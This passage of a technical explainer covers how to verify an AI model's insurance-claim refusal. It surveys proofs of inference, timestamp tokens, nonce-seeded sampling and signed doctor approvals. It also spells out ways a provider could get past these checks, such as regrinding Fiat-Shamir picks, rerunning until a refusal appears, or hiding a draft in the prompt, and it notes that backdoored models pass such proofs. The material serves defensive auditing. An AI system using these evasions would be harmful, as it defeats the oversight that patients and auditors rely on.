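Two other systems prove only a random part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) used Sampled Layerwise Proofs on a model with 70 billion weights. The main result so far from FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, is on a model with 0.6 billion weights.

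| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | By default, one token after a text of 1,024 tokens | 59 s alone, about 9 s each in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 s | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | A whole reply, in a text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
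| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B, 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of the computation | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | 46 s | Processor-only server with 2 TB of memory |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | 153 random samples from one response | 450 s | 8 MiB | 10 ms for a proof of this size | One RTX 6000D GPU |

For the patient, how much of the reply a proof covers matters more than how fast it runs. FlashProve's default proof establishes only that one token was the model's top choice after the text before it. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short can pass as complete. Suppose the model wrote "The surgery is not covered unless a second scan confirms the diagnosis." The insurer could keep only the first five words and still have a valid proof.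 Sable would expose the cut because it covers every generated token, the rule for when to stop and the random choices.

Sable, however, isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a provider using it with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open models and auditors who can handle large files. FlashProve hides the weights. Song designed FlashProve-Next to hide them too, along with the hidden prompt and the model's hidden reasoning, but lists part of the argument that the fastest version keeps them secret as an open problem.

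The patient's expert also has to trust the program that checks the proof. Anthropic released two such programs for FlashProve, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A Lean proof shows that the slow program accepts only what the protocol's security theorem covers, and the two programs gave the same result on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

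An insurer that only wants to know whether its provider is cheating can use a method that needs less computation. The similarly named *Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which the insurer's own computer would check the server's matrix products as the answer arrives. The server does no extra work, and for Llama 4 the insurer stores 3.3 GB instead of about 400 GB of weights. But the patient would have to trust the insurer that the checks passed.

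### The model in the proof and the model in service

A proof concerns an exact function, but ordinary floating-point servers don't compute one, because their output for the same input can change with the load. FlashProve, Sable and Sampled Layerwise Proofs all replace the model with a version that uses only integers. The proofs apply only to this version, which is a different model from the original.

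On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with its 16-bit counterpart at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. Lim and Yong found about 85 percent agreement for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Their first version stored some of its internal numbers in only 12 bits and wrote nonsense, but a commitment to it would have been just as valid.

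These disagreements don't necessarily make the answers worse. On two exam-style benchmarks, Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An insurer would still need to test the integer model on its own claims, because a refusal can depend on a single word.

Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself, so the customer receives exactly the text that the proof covers. The insurer's manifest must then name the integer version, and any regulatory approval must cover it. If the provider instead serves the floating-point model and proves the integer one, the integer model may recommend paying a claim that the served model refused, in which case no valid proof of the refusal will exist. Lim and Yong add that a proof of a replay on the integer model isn't evidence that the earlier floating-point run took place.

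Song instead leaves the served model unchanged. A hardware or software vendor would publish the largest rounding error each kind of operation can cause, and the provider would commit to these limits (which Song calls rounding contracts) together with the weights. The serving software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation while the model runs. Afterwards, the proof recalculates a block from its recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within the limit. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, small errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

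In tests on five models, Song found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic or in 1.96 million rows of other operations. But the security argument assumes that real GPU software stays within the vendors' limits, which nobody has proved. The tolerance also gives the provider some freedom to choose between tokens with nearly equal scores. Song keeps that freedom small by requiring the software to compute the scores at 32-bit precision.

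### Proving a random sample

Lim and Yong divide the run into chunks, 163 of them for Llama-2-70B. The provider first commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks, a step they call sealing, and only then learns which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer. In the 70B run, it also proved three of the other 161.

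If exactly one of those 161 chunks is false, three random picks have a 3/161, or 1.9 percent, chance of finding it, and twenty picks have a 12.4 percent chance. An auditor who kept checking a service with the same fault, making three random picks each time, would need 37 audits for an even chance of catching it and 160 for a 95 percent chance.

The patient has only one refusal to check, but sealing still helps because an auditor can later demand proofs of more chunks, or all of them, under the same commitments. An insurer could seal every run, prove a few chunks each time, and prove the rest only when a patient disputes the decision. The provider would have to store the activations until then or be able to recompute them exactly.

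Checking a sample of chunks works only if the provider can't predict which ones will be picked. The Fiat-Shamir transform picks them using a hash of the provider's own commitments. A dishonest provider can commit to a false run, see which chunks the hash selects, and try again with slightly different commitments if the selection would expose the false run. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. Even if half of the 161 chunks were false, a sample of three would miss all the false ones about once in eight attempts.

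The proposed remedy is for an outside service to record exactly one set of commitments for each request before anyone knows the random number that determines the picks. That number could come from the auditor or from a public source at an agreed time. The software accepts such a number, but the outside service doesn't exist yet. The experiments also used public parameters generated on the spot, and whoever generates such parameters may be able to forge proofs.

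### What FlashProve-Next lets through

Song deals with repeated attempts mainly by taking many more samples. FlashProve-Next has two public thresholds, both 0.5 by default. The first caps the share of the computation that may fall outside the rounding limits, with each part weighted by the compute it takes. The second caps the share of generated tokens that may break the sampling rule.

The samples come from three separate pools: the work on the prompt, the work on the answer, and the choice of tokens. This separation matters for an insurer, which sends a long file and gets a short answer. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the answer accounts for about 5 percent of the computation, so if all the samples came from a single pool, a provider could generate the whole answer with a cheap model and stay far below the threshold.

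By the spot-check formula, 105 random samples all miss the bad half of a pool with probability 0.5^105, or 2^−105. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service, which raises the chance of a successful fraud to about 2^−41, just inside the target of 2^−40. Stricter thresholds require more samples, and the cost of proving grows roughly in proportion:

| Threshold | Samples per pool | Total samples | Approximate cost relative to the default |
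|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

By the same formula, a threshold of 0.01 would take about 21,700 samples, or 69 times the default. The Qwen3-0.6B result in the earlier table used 153 samples, an external seed and a weaker security target.

Song writes that, at the default threshold, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still be accepted. The proved guarantee covers only violations above that threshold, although the sampling looks stricter, since 105 draws would almost certainly hit a bad block if nearly half were bad.

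Small changes are more dangerous to the patient than large ones. If one token in a 300-token recommendation is false, 105 random draws miss it about 70 percent of the time, and that token could be the "not" in "not covered". Song explicitly excludes this kind of tampering, in which the provider runs the full computation and then alters a few tokens. The design mainly targets providers that cheat to save money, for instance by sending a request to a cheaper model, which makes nearly every block bad.

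Even some large savings are hard to detect. In one of Song's tests, skipping half the layers saved 38 percent of the computation, yet almost every block passed. They passed because the inputs to the skipped steps were recorded as zeros, and zero multiplied by any weights gives zero. Song now also counts a block as bad if certain blocks that feed into it are bad, which raises the measured share of bad blocks from about 0.01 percent to 38 percent. That is still below the default threshold, so an insurer should want a stricter one.

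A provider running an 80-layer model could still process the prompt honestly through six layers and then replace the prompt's activations with zeros. Song estimates that this would save 92 percent of the work on the affected text while keeping the bad share near 4 percent. Song excludes the trick as exotic but did not measure its effect on the answers. In the insurer's case, the affected text could be most of the medical file.

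### Cheaper and weaker evidence

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds little computation. The provider commits to the model's activations in a tree similar to a Merkle tree, but arranged to fit the grids of numbers inside a model. The verifier then asks for selected values, mostly from the layers that most affect the output. With Llama 2, this added 0.97 percent to the provider's computing time, and checking took 0.12 percent as long as the run itself.

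The commitment makes it practically impossible to change an activation afterwards, but Baser and colleagues offer only a statistical assurance that the activations came from the right computation. That assurance depends on which layers the verifier asks about. A provider that could predict those layers might confine its changes to the others.

The path-opening protocol of Anchuri and colleagues also takes little compute, and it recalculates the numbers it opens, but its guarantee doesn't cover similar models or small alterations. They recommend it when a client sends many requests or a provider faces penalties if caught cheating.

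Lim and Yong's proofs are much slower than path-opening or TensorCommitments, but they verify the arithmetic of every chunk they cover, within the tolerances built into their equations, and the verifier doesn't need the weights. Sealing followed by a full proof is therefore the better choice for a single disputed refusal. The other two methods are better suited to a regulator monitoring thousands of decisions to catch a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model. All three can reveal something about the model, since Lim and Yong make no claim to zero knowledge, Anchuri and colleagues reveal unencrypted activations, and Baser and colleagues' setup publishes the model.

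### What even a perfect proof leaves out

A proof of inference ties the refusal to a commitment, but it doesn't show that a regulator approved the committed model or that anyone tested it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, propose proving a secret model's benchmark results with the same kind of cryptography. If the benchmark proof and the refusal proof used the same commitment, the patient could tell that the tested model was the one that refused the claim. People would still have to judge how well the benchmark measured fair treatment of patients. A model with a hidden backdoor would also pass, since the proof only shows that the provider ran the weights it committed to.

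The proof does not check whether the prompt is accurate. If the insurer left the second scan out of the file, or a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis, the proof would still correctly show what version 4.2 recommends for that file, even though the file misdescribes the patient.

The proof also doesn't show when the model ran. Song's proof shows that the provider holds a record of a valid computation, but the provider could have made that record at any time. An insurer that hosts its own model could therefore produce both the refusal and its proof after the complaint arrived. Sable and FlashProve-Next both use a nonce from the client, but here the client is the insurer, so the nonce can't prove to the patient when the model ran.

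## Showing when an output was produced

The record of the refusal can contain at least four times, and it is easy to mistake one for another. On the day of the decision they might look like this (the times are invented):

| Time | Event | Whose clock |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:36 | The model finishes the recommendation | The machine that runs the model |
| 14:02:37 | The software signs the receipt | The same machine |
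| 14:02:41 | A timestamp authority stamps the receipt's hash | The authority |
| 14:09:00 | A transparency log adds the receipt | The log operator |

These events can happen far apart. The model could have written the recommendation a month before the software signed the receipt, and the insurer could have waited another month before sending it to the authority. The time field in the AIR receipt is confusingly named "issued at", but Tsyrulnikov defines it as the moment the model finished, and the receipt has no field for the time of signing.

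The patient mainly wants to know when the model ran. No outsider observed that, so the insurer can only show that it happened between two events that outsiders can date. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain how to establish each limit. To show that a document existed before a given moment, someone has to cause an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe. To show that it was created after a given moment, its author has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then.

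### The machine's own clock

A TEE protects the program that runs the model, but it doesn't give the program a reliable clock, so even an unaltered program may sign the wrong time. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the program takes the time from the host machine, according to Tsyrulnikov, so whoever controls the host can set the clock to a false time. On Intel's TDX, the program can read a counter in the processor, but changes in the processor's speed can distort it.

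The program could ask a time server instead. With Network Time Security (NTS), an internet standard from 2020, the program and the server agree on secret keys and use them to authenticate each reply. The host can then delay a reply but can't forge one. However, a saved reply wouldn't prove the time to the patient, because the program holds the same keys as the server and could have written the reply itself.

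Roughtime, a protocol that Google introduced in 2016, gives better evidence. The server signs each reply with its private key, and the signature covers a nonce from the client, so anyone can check the reply later. A client can ask several servers in turn and derive each nonce from the previous reply, which proves the order of the replies. If their times contradict that order, the client has signed proof that at least one server was wrong.

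The precision of a timestamp usually matters less than whether the insurer could have chosen the time itself. EU rules for financial trading, adopted in 2016, required firms that use high-frequency algorithms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time. The limit for trades negotiated by voice was one second. But in a dispute over a letter from eighteen months ago, even an error of a minute would hardly matter.

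### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that keeps a copy of every document and records when it arrived. The service can read every document, needs a lot of storage, and may lose the copies. The paper solves these problems by having the client send only a hash. The service adds the time, signs the result and returns it, so it doesn't need to keep anything. But a dishonest service could still sign a false date, perhaps as a favour to a large customer such as the insurer.

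Their main remedy is to link the timestamps. Suppose the insurer makes request number 5,001. It receives a signed certificate containing the insurer's hash and the time, the hash and time from request 5,000, and another hash covering the earlier links. When the next request arrives, the service tells the insurer which client made it. If the patient suspects collusion, an expert can ask that client for certificate 5,002, check that it contains the insurer's hash, and continue along the chain.

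To backdate the refusal, the service would have to insert the refusal's hash into certificates that other clients already hold. It can't postdate the refusal either, because the certificate would need data from requests that haven't arrived yet. The only remaining fraud is to invent a chain of false clients so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

Publishing hashes from the chain makes that much harder. Bayer and colleagues suggest printing them in newspaper advertisements, which many libraries keep on microfilm. They combine requests in a Merkle tree so that one printed hash covers them all. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), which includes photographs of Haber with the current hash in the New York Times.

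Haber and Stornetta also describe a scheme that needs no central service. The document's hash selects k users, effectively at random, and each must sign it along with the time. A forger needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If one user in ten is an accomplice and k is 20, finding such a document takes about 10^20 attempts.

A transparency log provides the same kind of evidence. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) describes a service that checks a signed statement against its rules, adds it to a log and returns a signed proof of registration. The service may issue a fresh proof for an old entry, so a proof can be dated later than the entry's inclusion in the log. The best evidence of the inclusion date is a root hash that someone outside the service saved at the time. If the insurer's receipt leads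 to a root hash that a newspaper printed on March 3, the receipt existed by March 3, even if the log operator's clock was wrong.

### A timestamp token, step by step

Most organisations use a simpler system in which they trust the authority. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, specify it in a standard usually known by its number, RFC 3161. To stamp the refusal:

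1. The insurer's software hashes the signed receipt and sends the hash to the authority, along with the name of the hash function and, optionally, a nonce.
2. The authority checks that it accepts this hash function and that the hash has the right length. It never sees the receipt.
3. The authority creates a token containing the hash, the current time in UTC, a unique serial number, a reference to its own policy and the nonce, if there was one. It may also give the accuracy of its clock. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
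4. The insurer's software checks the signature, the certificate and the hash. It also checks either the time or the nonce, to make sure that nobody has passed it an old reply. It then stores the token with the receipt.

Eighteen months later, the patient's expert hashes the receipt, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature. If the token has the time 14:02:41 and an accuracy of one second, the authority created the token between 14:02:40 and 14:02:42, so the receipt existed by 14:02:42.

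The nonce in this exchange shows only that the authority's reply is new, not when the receipt was created. The insurer could have requested a token for a year-old receipt.

If two tokens are each accurate to one second, their times must differ by more than two seconds to show which came first, unless both come from one authority that guarantees their order. This matters to an insurer that has to show that the doctor's review followed the output.

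A token also helps when a certificate has since expired or been revoked. The expert checks that the time in the token falls within the certificate's validity period and before any revocation. If it does, the signature was valid when it was made. Adams and colleagues advise getting the token within minutes or hours of signing.

The weak point is the authority's key, because anyone who steals it can create tokens with any date. Nobody can then trust tokens signed with that key, including the genuine ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority's own records of the tokens it issued may help separate genuine tokens from forged ones. They also suggest obtaining tokens from two authorities, which seems sensible for a decision that may end up in court.

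### What EU law presumes

Under EU law, a court can't reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic or isn't "qualified", according to Better Regulation's *Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps*, which reproduces the text in force since May 2024. The law presumes that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data haven't changed. The patient would therefore have to show that a qualified timestamp is wrong, whereas the insurer would have to show that an ordinary one is accurate.

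To qualify under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), a timestamp must bind the time to the data in a way that makes undetected changes difficult, use an accurate time source linked to UTC, and carry an advanced electronic signature or seal. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) names technical standards for this, including support for RFC 3161 over an encrypted web connection. Supervisors presume that a timestamping authority that follows these standards complies with the law, but it may prove compliance in other ways.

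ETSI, the European body that writes these standards, published a draft of one in January 2025. The draft requires clocks accurate to one second or better, which is 10,000 times looser than the 100 microseconds required of high-frequency traders. If a clock drifts outside its stated accuracy, the authority must stop issuing timestamps. According to the draft, the "qualified" label inside a token is only a claim, so the patient's expert should check the authority against the official trusted list.

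The presumption covers the time of the stamp and the integrity of the stamped data, but not when the model ran or whether it ran at all. If the insurer invents a refusal and sends its hash to a qualified authority, the authority will still issue a correctly dated token for the false record.

### Showing that an output is not older

The model could have written a recommendation the year before it received a token with the time 14:02:41. Haber and Stornetta recognised that if any amount of time can pass between a document's creation and its stamping, a timestamp is evidence only against backdating. To rule out an older document, the insurer needs an unpredictable value that didn't exist before a known time.

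The patient could supply that value. An app might send a nonce to the insurer with the claim, and the patient would then know that anything derived from the nonce was produced after it. But a court that didn't see the app create the nonce would have only the patient's word for when it was created.

The auditor needs evidence that the insurer could not have known the nonce before 14:02:10, so somebody else must generate it and record when they released it. If the insurer chose the nonce itself and got a timestamp token for it at 14:02:10, the token would show only that the nonce existed by then. The insurer could have chosen it a year earlier and used it in secret.

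A public randomness beacon publishes random values that anyone can use to help show when an output was produced. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes the US standards agency's own beacon, which publishes a new 512-bit value about once a minute. Each value comes with a time, an index, a signature and a link to earlier values. All past values stay available, so an auditor can look up when a given value appeared. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) sets out the format, which was still a draft in January 2025.

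The auditor has to trust that nobody leaked a value before its publication. A beacon that follows the NIST format can mix in outside values to prove that its operator didn't compute certain values long in advance. The quicknet service that drand (2023) announced spreads the trust over several operators and publishes a value every three seconds. Cloudflare's *Randomness generation* explains that each value is a signature that a minimum number of operators must make together. Anyone can predict the message they will sign, but a group smaller than that minimum can't produce the signature early.

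An insurer could also use two ordinary timestamp tokens. It would get the first for its request to the model and use the hash of that token as the nonce. Since the insurer can't forge the authority's signature, it couldn't have known the hash before the authority issued the token. It would then get the second token for the finished receipt. This requires trust only in the authority, and it also fixes the request before the insurer sees any output.

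### Getting the nonce into the output

Even a perfect nonce can't show when an output was produced if the software only copies it into the receipt. Suppose the model writes a refusal on Monday. On Tuesday at 14:02:10 a beacon publishes a value, and the insurer's software puts it into a receipt with the hash of Monday's refusal. The software signs the receipt at 14:02:37 and gets a token at 14:02:41. Every check succeeds, but the evidence only shows that the receipt was signed on Tuesday afternoon. A TEE could prevent this if its approved program always runs the model after receiving the nonce and never signs a stored output, but the patient would then have to trust that program and the hardware.

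A better method is to make the output depend on the nonce. Haber and Stornetta observed that a timestamp can limit a document's date in both directions if stamping is part of creating the document. Their example was a telephone switch that needs data from the previous call before it can process the next one. For a language model, the natural place for the nonce is the seed that determines the random choice of words. In Sable, the proof system described earlier, Solberg computes the seed as

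seed = SHA-256(label, nonce, weight commitment, hash of the prompt, sampling settings)

At each position, the software hashes the seed with the position number to get an effectively random fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives "not" a probability of 50 percent, "excluded" 30 percent and "covered" 20 percent. A fraction below 0.5 selects "not", one from 0.5 to 0.8 selects "excluded", and a higher one selects "covered". If Tuesday's nonce leads to 0.62, the next word must be "excluded", and Monday's refusal would match Tuesday's nonce only by chance.

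The longer an old text is, the less likely it is to match a new seed by luck. Karvonen and colleagues found that about 85 percent of tokens match even with a wrong seed. At that rate, an old text of 300 tokens would fit a new seed less than once in 10^21 attempts, but a text of ten tokens would fit about 20 percent of the time. If the model gives the single word "refuse" a 95 percent probability, almost any nonce produces it, so the word can't be dated this way.

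The patient's expert must also be able to check that the insurer used the seed. A Sable proof covers the seed and every choice that follows from it. Token-DiFR can test the same thing statistically with a trusted copy of the model. Without one of these, the insurer could claim without evidence that it derived the seed from the nonce.

The method fails entirely at temperature 0, where the model's output involves no randomness. Solberg notes that the nonce then plays no role and that a server can reuse an old proof when someone repeats a prompt. Solberg calls this harmless, and it is for a customer who only wants a correct answer, but it means the proof can't show when the model ran. The sample manifest for claims-review 4.2 sets the temperature to 0, so the insurer would have to raise it and accept some randomness in how the model words its recommendation, and perhaps in what it recommends.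 The insurer could instead generate the recommendation at temperature 0 and sample only the written reasons, but the nonce would then date only the reasons.

Putting the nonce in the prompt is a weaker alternative. A proof of the run must be newer than the nonce, because the nonce is part of the input. But the model will often write the same text whatever the nonce is, so the insurer could have obtained the text earlier from a run with a different nonce.

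### What can happen in 31 seconds

Suppose an independent service issues the nonce at 14:02:10, the insurer's software derives the seed from it, and the authority stamps the receipt at 14:02:41. If the seed check succeeds on a text of reasonable length, the model generated the text within those 31 seconds. If both clocks are accurate to one second, the window could be as long as 33 seconds. The insurer can't have written the refusal after the complaint arrived or taken it from last year's files.

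The insurer could still have generated many recommendations in the window and kept one. In Sable, the seed depends on the prompt as well as the nonce, so adding a space to the prompt produces a new seed and possibly a different answer. Suppose the model recommends refusing this claim 10 percent of the time. If the insurer runs 32 slightly different prompts at once, which a single modern GPU can handle, it has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one refusal. It could timestamp that one and delete the rest. It could also timestamp all 32 and decide later which to show. An RFC 3161 token doesn't identify who requested it, so the patient can't tell from one token how many others exist.

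If the insurer can choose when to run the model, a beacon makes it easier to rerun the model until it refuses the claim. A beacon that publishes a value every three seconds gives 28,800 values a day. If the model would refuse the claim once in a thousand runs, an insurer that ran it once with each value would get about 29 refusals a day, each correctly shown to have been produced within a narrow window of time.

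Solberg discusses a similar trick, in which a server refuses requests until it receives a nonce that leads to a favourable seed. The suggested defences are to count the refusals for each prompt, or to send the nonce only after the server has committed to answering. The insurer would therefore fix the exact prompt first, then get one nonce for it from a service that records the claim number. If the insurer says that the run crashed and asks for another nonce, the service records that too, so the patient can see how many attempts the claim took. The service would have to be independent of the insurer, and it would record only runs that the insurer wants to use as evidence. The insurer could still try the model privately beforehand to find out what it is likely to recommend.

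Those private trials also let the insurer present old text as new. The insurer could take a refusal that it generated in the morning, or that an employee wrote by hand, and add it to the afternoon's prompt with an instruction to repeat it word for word. At each step, the model would then give almost all the probability to the draft's next word, so nearly any seed would reproduce the draft. The proof, the seed and both times would be genuine, even though the text could be hours or months old. The instruction would be in the prompt, possibly deep inside a long medical file, so the patient's expert has to read everything the model received, not just check its hash.

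## Signing a human approval

The evidence described so far would look the same if no doctor had ever opened the file. To support its third claim, the insurer needs the doctor's signature on the refusal. But a valid signature shows only that somebody used a key, so the patient also needs evidence linking the doctor to the key and the key to this refusal.

| Link | What it can prove | What it assumes |
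|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Someone with convincing documents applied | The documents and the checker were honest |
| Enrolment | A registrar recorded this key under the doctor's name | The doctor, and not someone else, received the key |
| Custody | The key is inside a genuine security chip | The doctor still has the device and doesn't lend it |
| Presence check | Someone touched the device, or passed a PIN or fingerprint check | That person was the doctor |
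| Display | The software recorded a hash of the text it was to display | The screen showed that text |
| Signature | The key signed this exact decision | The doctor knew what the key was signing |

### From the doctor to the key

Identity proofing means checking that applicants are who they say they are. The insurer might compare the doctor's face with a passport photo and look up the medical licence in a public register. NIST grades such checks, and its highest level requires a trained agent to deal with the applicant directly and record a biometric, such as a face scan.

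Enrolment registers a key in that person's name. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), one of four 2026 proposals for signed human approvals, describes a careful enrolment procedure for phones that works much like the remote attestation of a server. The enrolment service sends a nonce, and the phone creates a key in its secure hardware and returns an attestation that leads back to its platform, such as Apple's or Android's. The service checks the nonce and confirms that the key is in hardware and is the one the applicant wants to enrol. Without the last check, an attacker could present a genuine attestation from someone else's phone and enrol a different key.

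These checks establish what kind of device holds the key, but the patient still has to trust whoever keeps the list of names. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) specifies a format called the EMILIA receipt and warns that whoever controls the list can enrol their own key under a legitimate approver's name. Schrock therefore wants the employer, not the company that runs the approval software, to sign the list. If that company runs the list, a second party has to countersign every entry.

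This protects an insurer from its software supplier, but it doesn't protect patients from the insurer. The countersigner can be one of the insurer's own administrators, and an insurer that controls the list can register a key for the doctor and give it to a script. Having a medical licensing board or an outside certificate authority register the keys would protect patients better.

Schrock sorts keys into three classes by who holds them. Class A keys are stored in a phone, laptop or security key that checks a PIN or biometric before signing. Class B keys are stored in software on the approver's side. With class C keys, the operator of the approval system signs for the approver after the approver logs in, and Schrock advises treating the result as the operator's own assertion. An insurer that runs its own approval system with class C keys has little more evidence of approval than a database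 row would provide.

### What a touch proves

WebAuthn is the standard behind passkeys, the key pairs that now replace many passwords. W3C completed its third version, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August. A website sends a random challenge to an authenticator, such as a security key, phone or laptop. The authenticator signs the challenge together with the site's address and several one-bit flags.

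One flag records user presence, which usually means that someone touched the device. It doesn't show whether that person was the doctor or a cleaner. Another flag records user verification, which means that someone entered the right PIN or passed a fingerprint or face check. That is better evidence, but W3C notes that several people may know the same PIN or have enrolled fingerprints on the same device, and the standard counts them all as one user. Websites also shouldn't rely on the verification flag the first time a key sets it, because nothing yet connects that PIN or fingerprint to the account's owner.

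An authenticator can be an ordinary program, which could be written to set both flags with nobody present. An insurer can guard against this by requiring an attestation of the authenticator's make when the doctor enrols. It can also reject keys flagged as eligible for backup, since they may be copied to other devices.

W3C's introduction describes the signed reply as proof of the user's "presence and consent". But W3C defines consent more carefully, to include reading and understanding the prompt, and treats a gesture such as a touch as only a common way to indicate it.

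Companies have begun to sell such gestures as approvals for AI agents. Lagonsin (2026) reported in March, in *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions*, that the security-key maker Yubico had joined IBM and the identity company Auth0 in a framework for high-risk actions. Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting describes how it works in an article written with Yubico. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine determines whether a person must approve it. If so, Auth0 sends that person a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", and the person approves by tapping a YubiKey.

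According to Kaul, the tap ties the approval to "a specific verified identity" and provides "non-repudiation", meaning that the approver can't later deny it. A tap alone can't prove who approved the request, because anyone holding the key can tap it. The employer's enrolment records link the key to a name. Kaul also doesn't say that the key signs the text of the request. If it signs only a login challenge, the connection between the tap and the $500,000 depends on the logs of the companies that run the system.

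Yubico has since moved towards signing the action itself. The YubiKey 5.8, which Tarre (2026) reported on July 21 in *Yubico's YubiKey 5.8 adds digital signing features*, has a preview feature for this. Yubico's *Security key capabilities* explains that the key can sign raw data and that any standard software for this type of signature can check the result. The corresponding WebAuthn extension is still a proposal, according to the blog self-issued.

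### What the law already asks of a signature

The US rule 21 CFR Part 11, in force since 1997, covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, including those kept by drug makers. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The company must verify a person's identity before giving them a signature, and must never reassign that signature to anyone else. It must also ensure that using another person's signature would take at least two people working together.

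Part 11 doesn't cover an insurer's refusal letters, but the insurer could copy its requirement to state what each signature means. A doctor who hadn't opened the file would find it harder to explain signing "I read the full file and agree with the refusal" than signing "I released this letter". The rule for continuous sessions is less worth copying, because only the first signature needs two components, such as a user ID and a password, and each later one needs only one. A doctor could sign sixty refusals in a row by entering a password sixty times.

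In the EU, Regulation 910/2014 gives a qualified electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Only a natural person can make such a signature; an organisation uses an electronic seal. The signer needs an approved signing device and a certificate from a supervised company that has verified the signer's identity. The signer must also be able, with a high level of confidence, to keep sole control of the signing key.

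A qualified signature would largely solve the patient's problem with enrolment, because a supervised outside company would vouch for the doctor's identity. Its equivalence to a handwritten signature helps less, because a handwritten signature doesn't show that the doctor examined the case either.

### An EMILIA receipt for the refusal

Schrock designed the EMILIA receipt for AI agents that make payments, change passwords or delete data, but an insurer could use it for a refusal. Its software would first write the decision as a structured record called an action. It would then build a second record, the context, for the doctor to sign. In simplified form, with invented values, they might look like this:

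```
ACTION
type            refuse claim
target          claims system, claim 20417
parameters      outcome: refuse surgery
                medical file: sha256 51ab...
                recommendation: sha256 c90e...
                meaning: reviewed full file, agrees
proposer        claims-review 4.2
policy          surgery-refusals, version 3

CONTEXT
action hash     sha256 9f2c...
policy hash     sha256 77ab...
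proposer        claims-review 4.2
approver        doctor-118
nonce           R9w1...
issued          14:03:00
expires         14:33:00
display hash    sha256 4a8e...   (optional)
```

The software puts each record into a fixed format, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes, and then hashes it. The doctor's key signs the hash of the context. With an ordinary passkey, this hash replaces the random challenge a website would send. Since the context contains the action hash, the signature covers every line of both records, and nobody can move it to another patient's claim. EMILIA has no special field for the meaning of a signature, but the insurer can include one among the parameters, as here.

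The policy hash ties the approval to the version of the rules under which the insurer requested it. If version 3 requires a surgeon's approval, the insurer can't later claim that the doctor signed under version 2, which accepted any doctor.

The expiry time prevents someone from storing an approval and using it months later. It also limits how long the doctor can spend on the case after the request arrives. Schrock's example allows 15 minutes, which may be plenty for a bank transfer but is little time to review a long medical file.

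An approval can be used only once. Before the letter goes out, the claims system marks the approval as used, and it must reject any attempt to use it again. This works only among systems that share the same record of used approvals. Single use matters less for a refusal than for a payment, because sending the same letter twice does little harm.

The proposer can't also be the approver, so claims-review 4.2 can't approve its own recommendation under its own name. But the rule only compares names on a list. If the insurer has given the model's software a key registered to doctor-118, the software can sign the approval as doctor-118 and pass the check.

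A doctor who disagrees with the model signs a rejection, which ends that request and could be valuable evidence for the patient. However, the receipt enters the log when an approved action takes effect, so unless the insurer also logs rejections, it could hide the rejection and ask a second doctor. The doctor's signature also doesn't cover the time of signing, so the insurer should get a timestamp token for the approval too.

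Schrock has published computer-checked models of the rules, which confirm properties such as the ban on self-approval. The models don't cover the list of approvers or the use of passkeys. Schrock also acknowledges that the reference software doesn't yet apply the rule that downgrades a list signed only by the operator.

### What you see is what you sign

Suppose the insurer's software shows the doctor a recommendation to pay for the surgery but sends the key the hash of a refusal. When the doctor touches the key, it produces a valid signature on the refusal. More subtly, the software could show the right recommendation beside a medical file that is missing the second scan. Schrock calls this kind of deception "the gravest risk in this protocol". Engineers call the goal of preventing it "what you see is what you sign".

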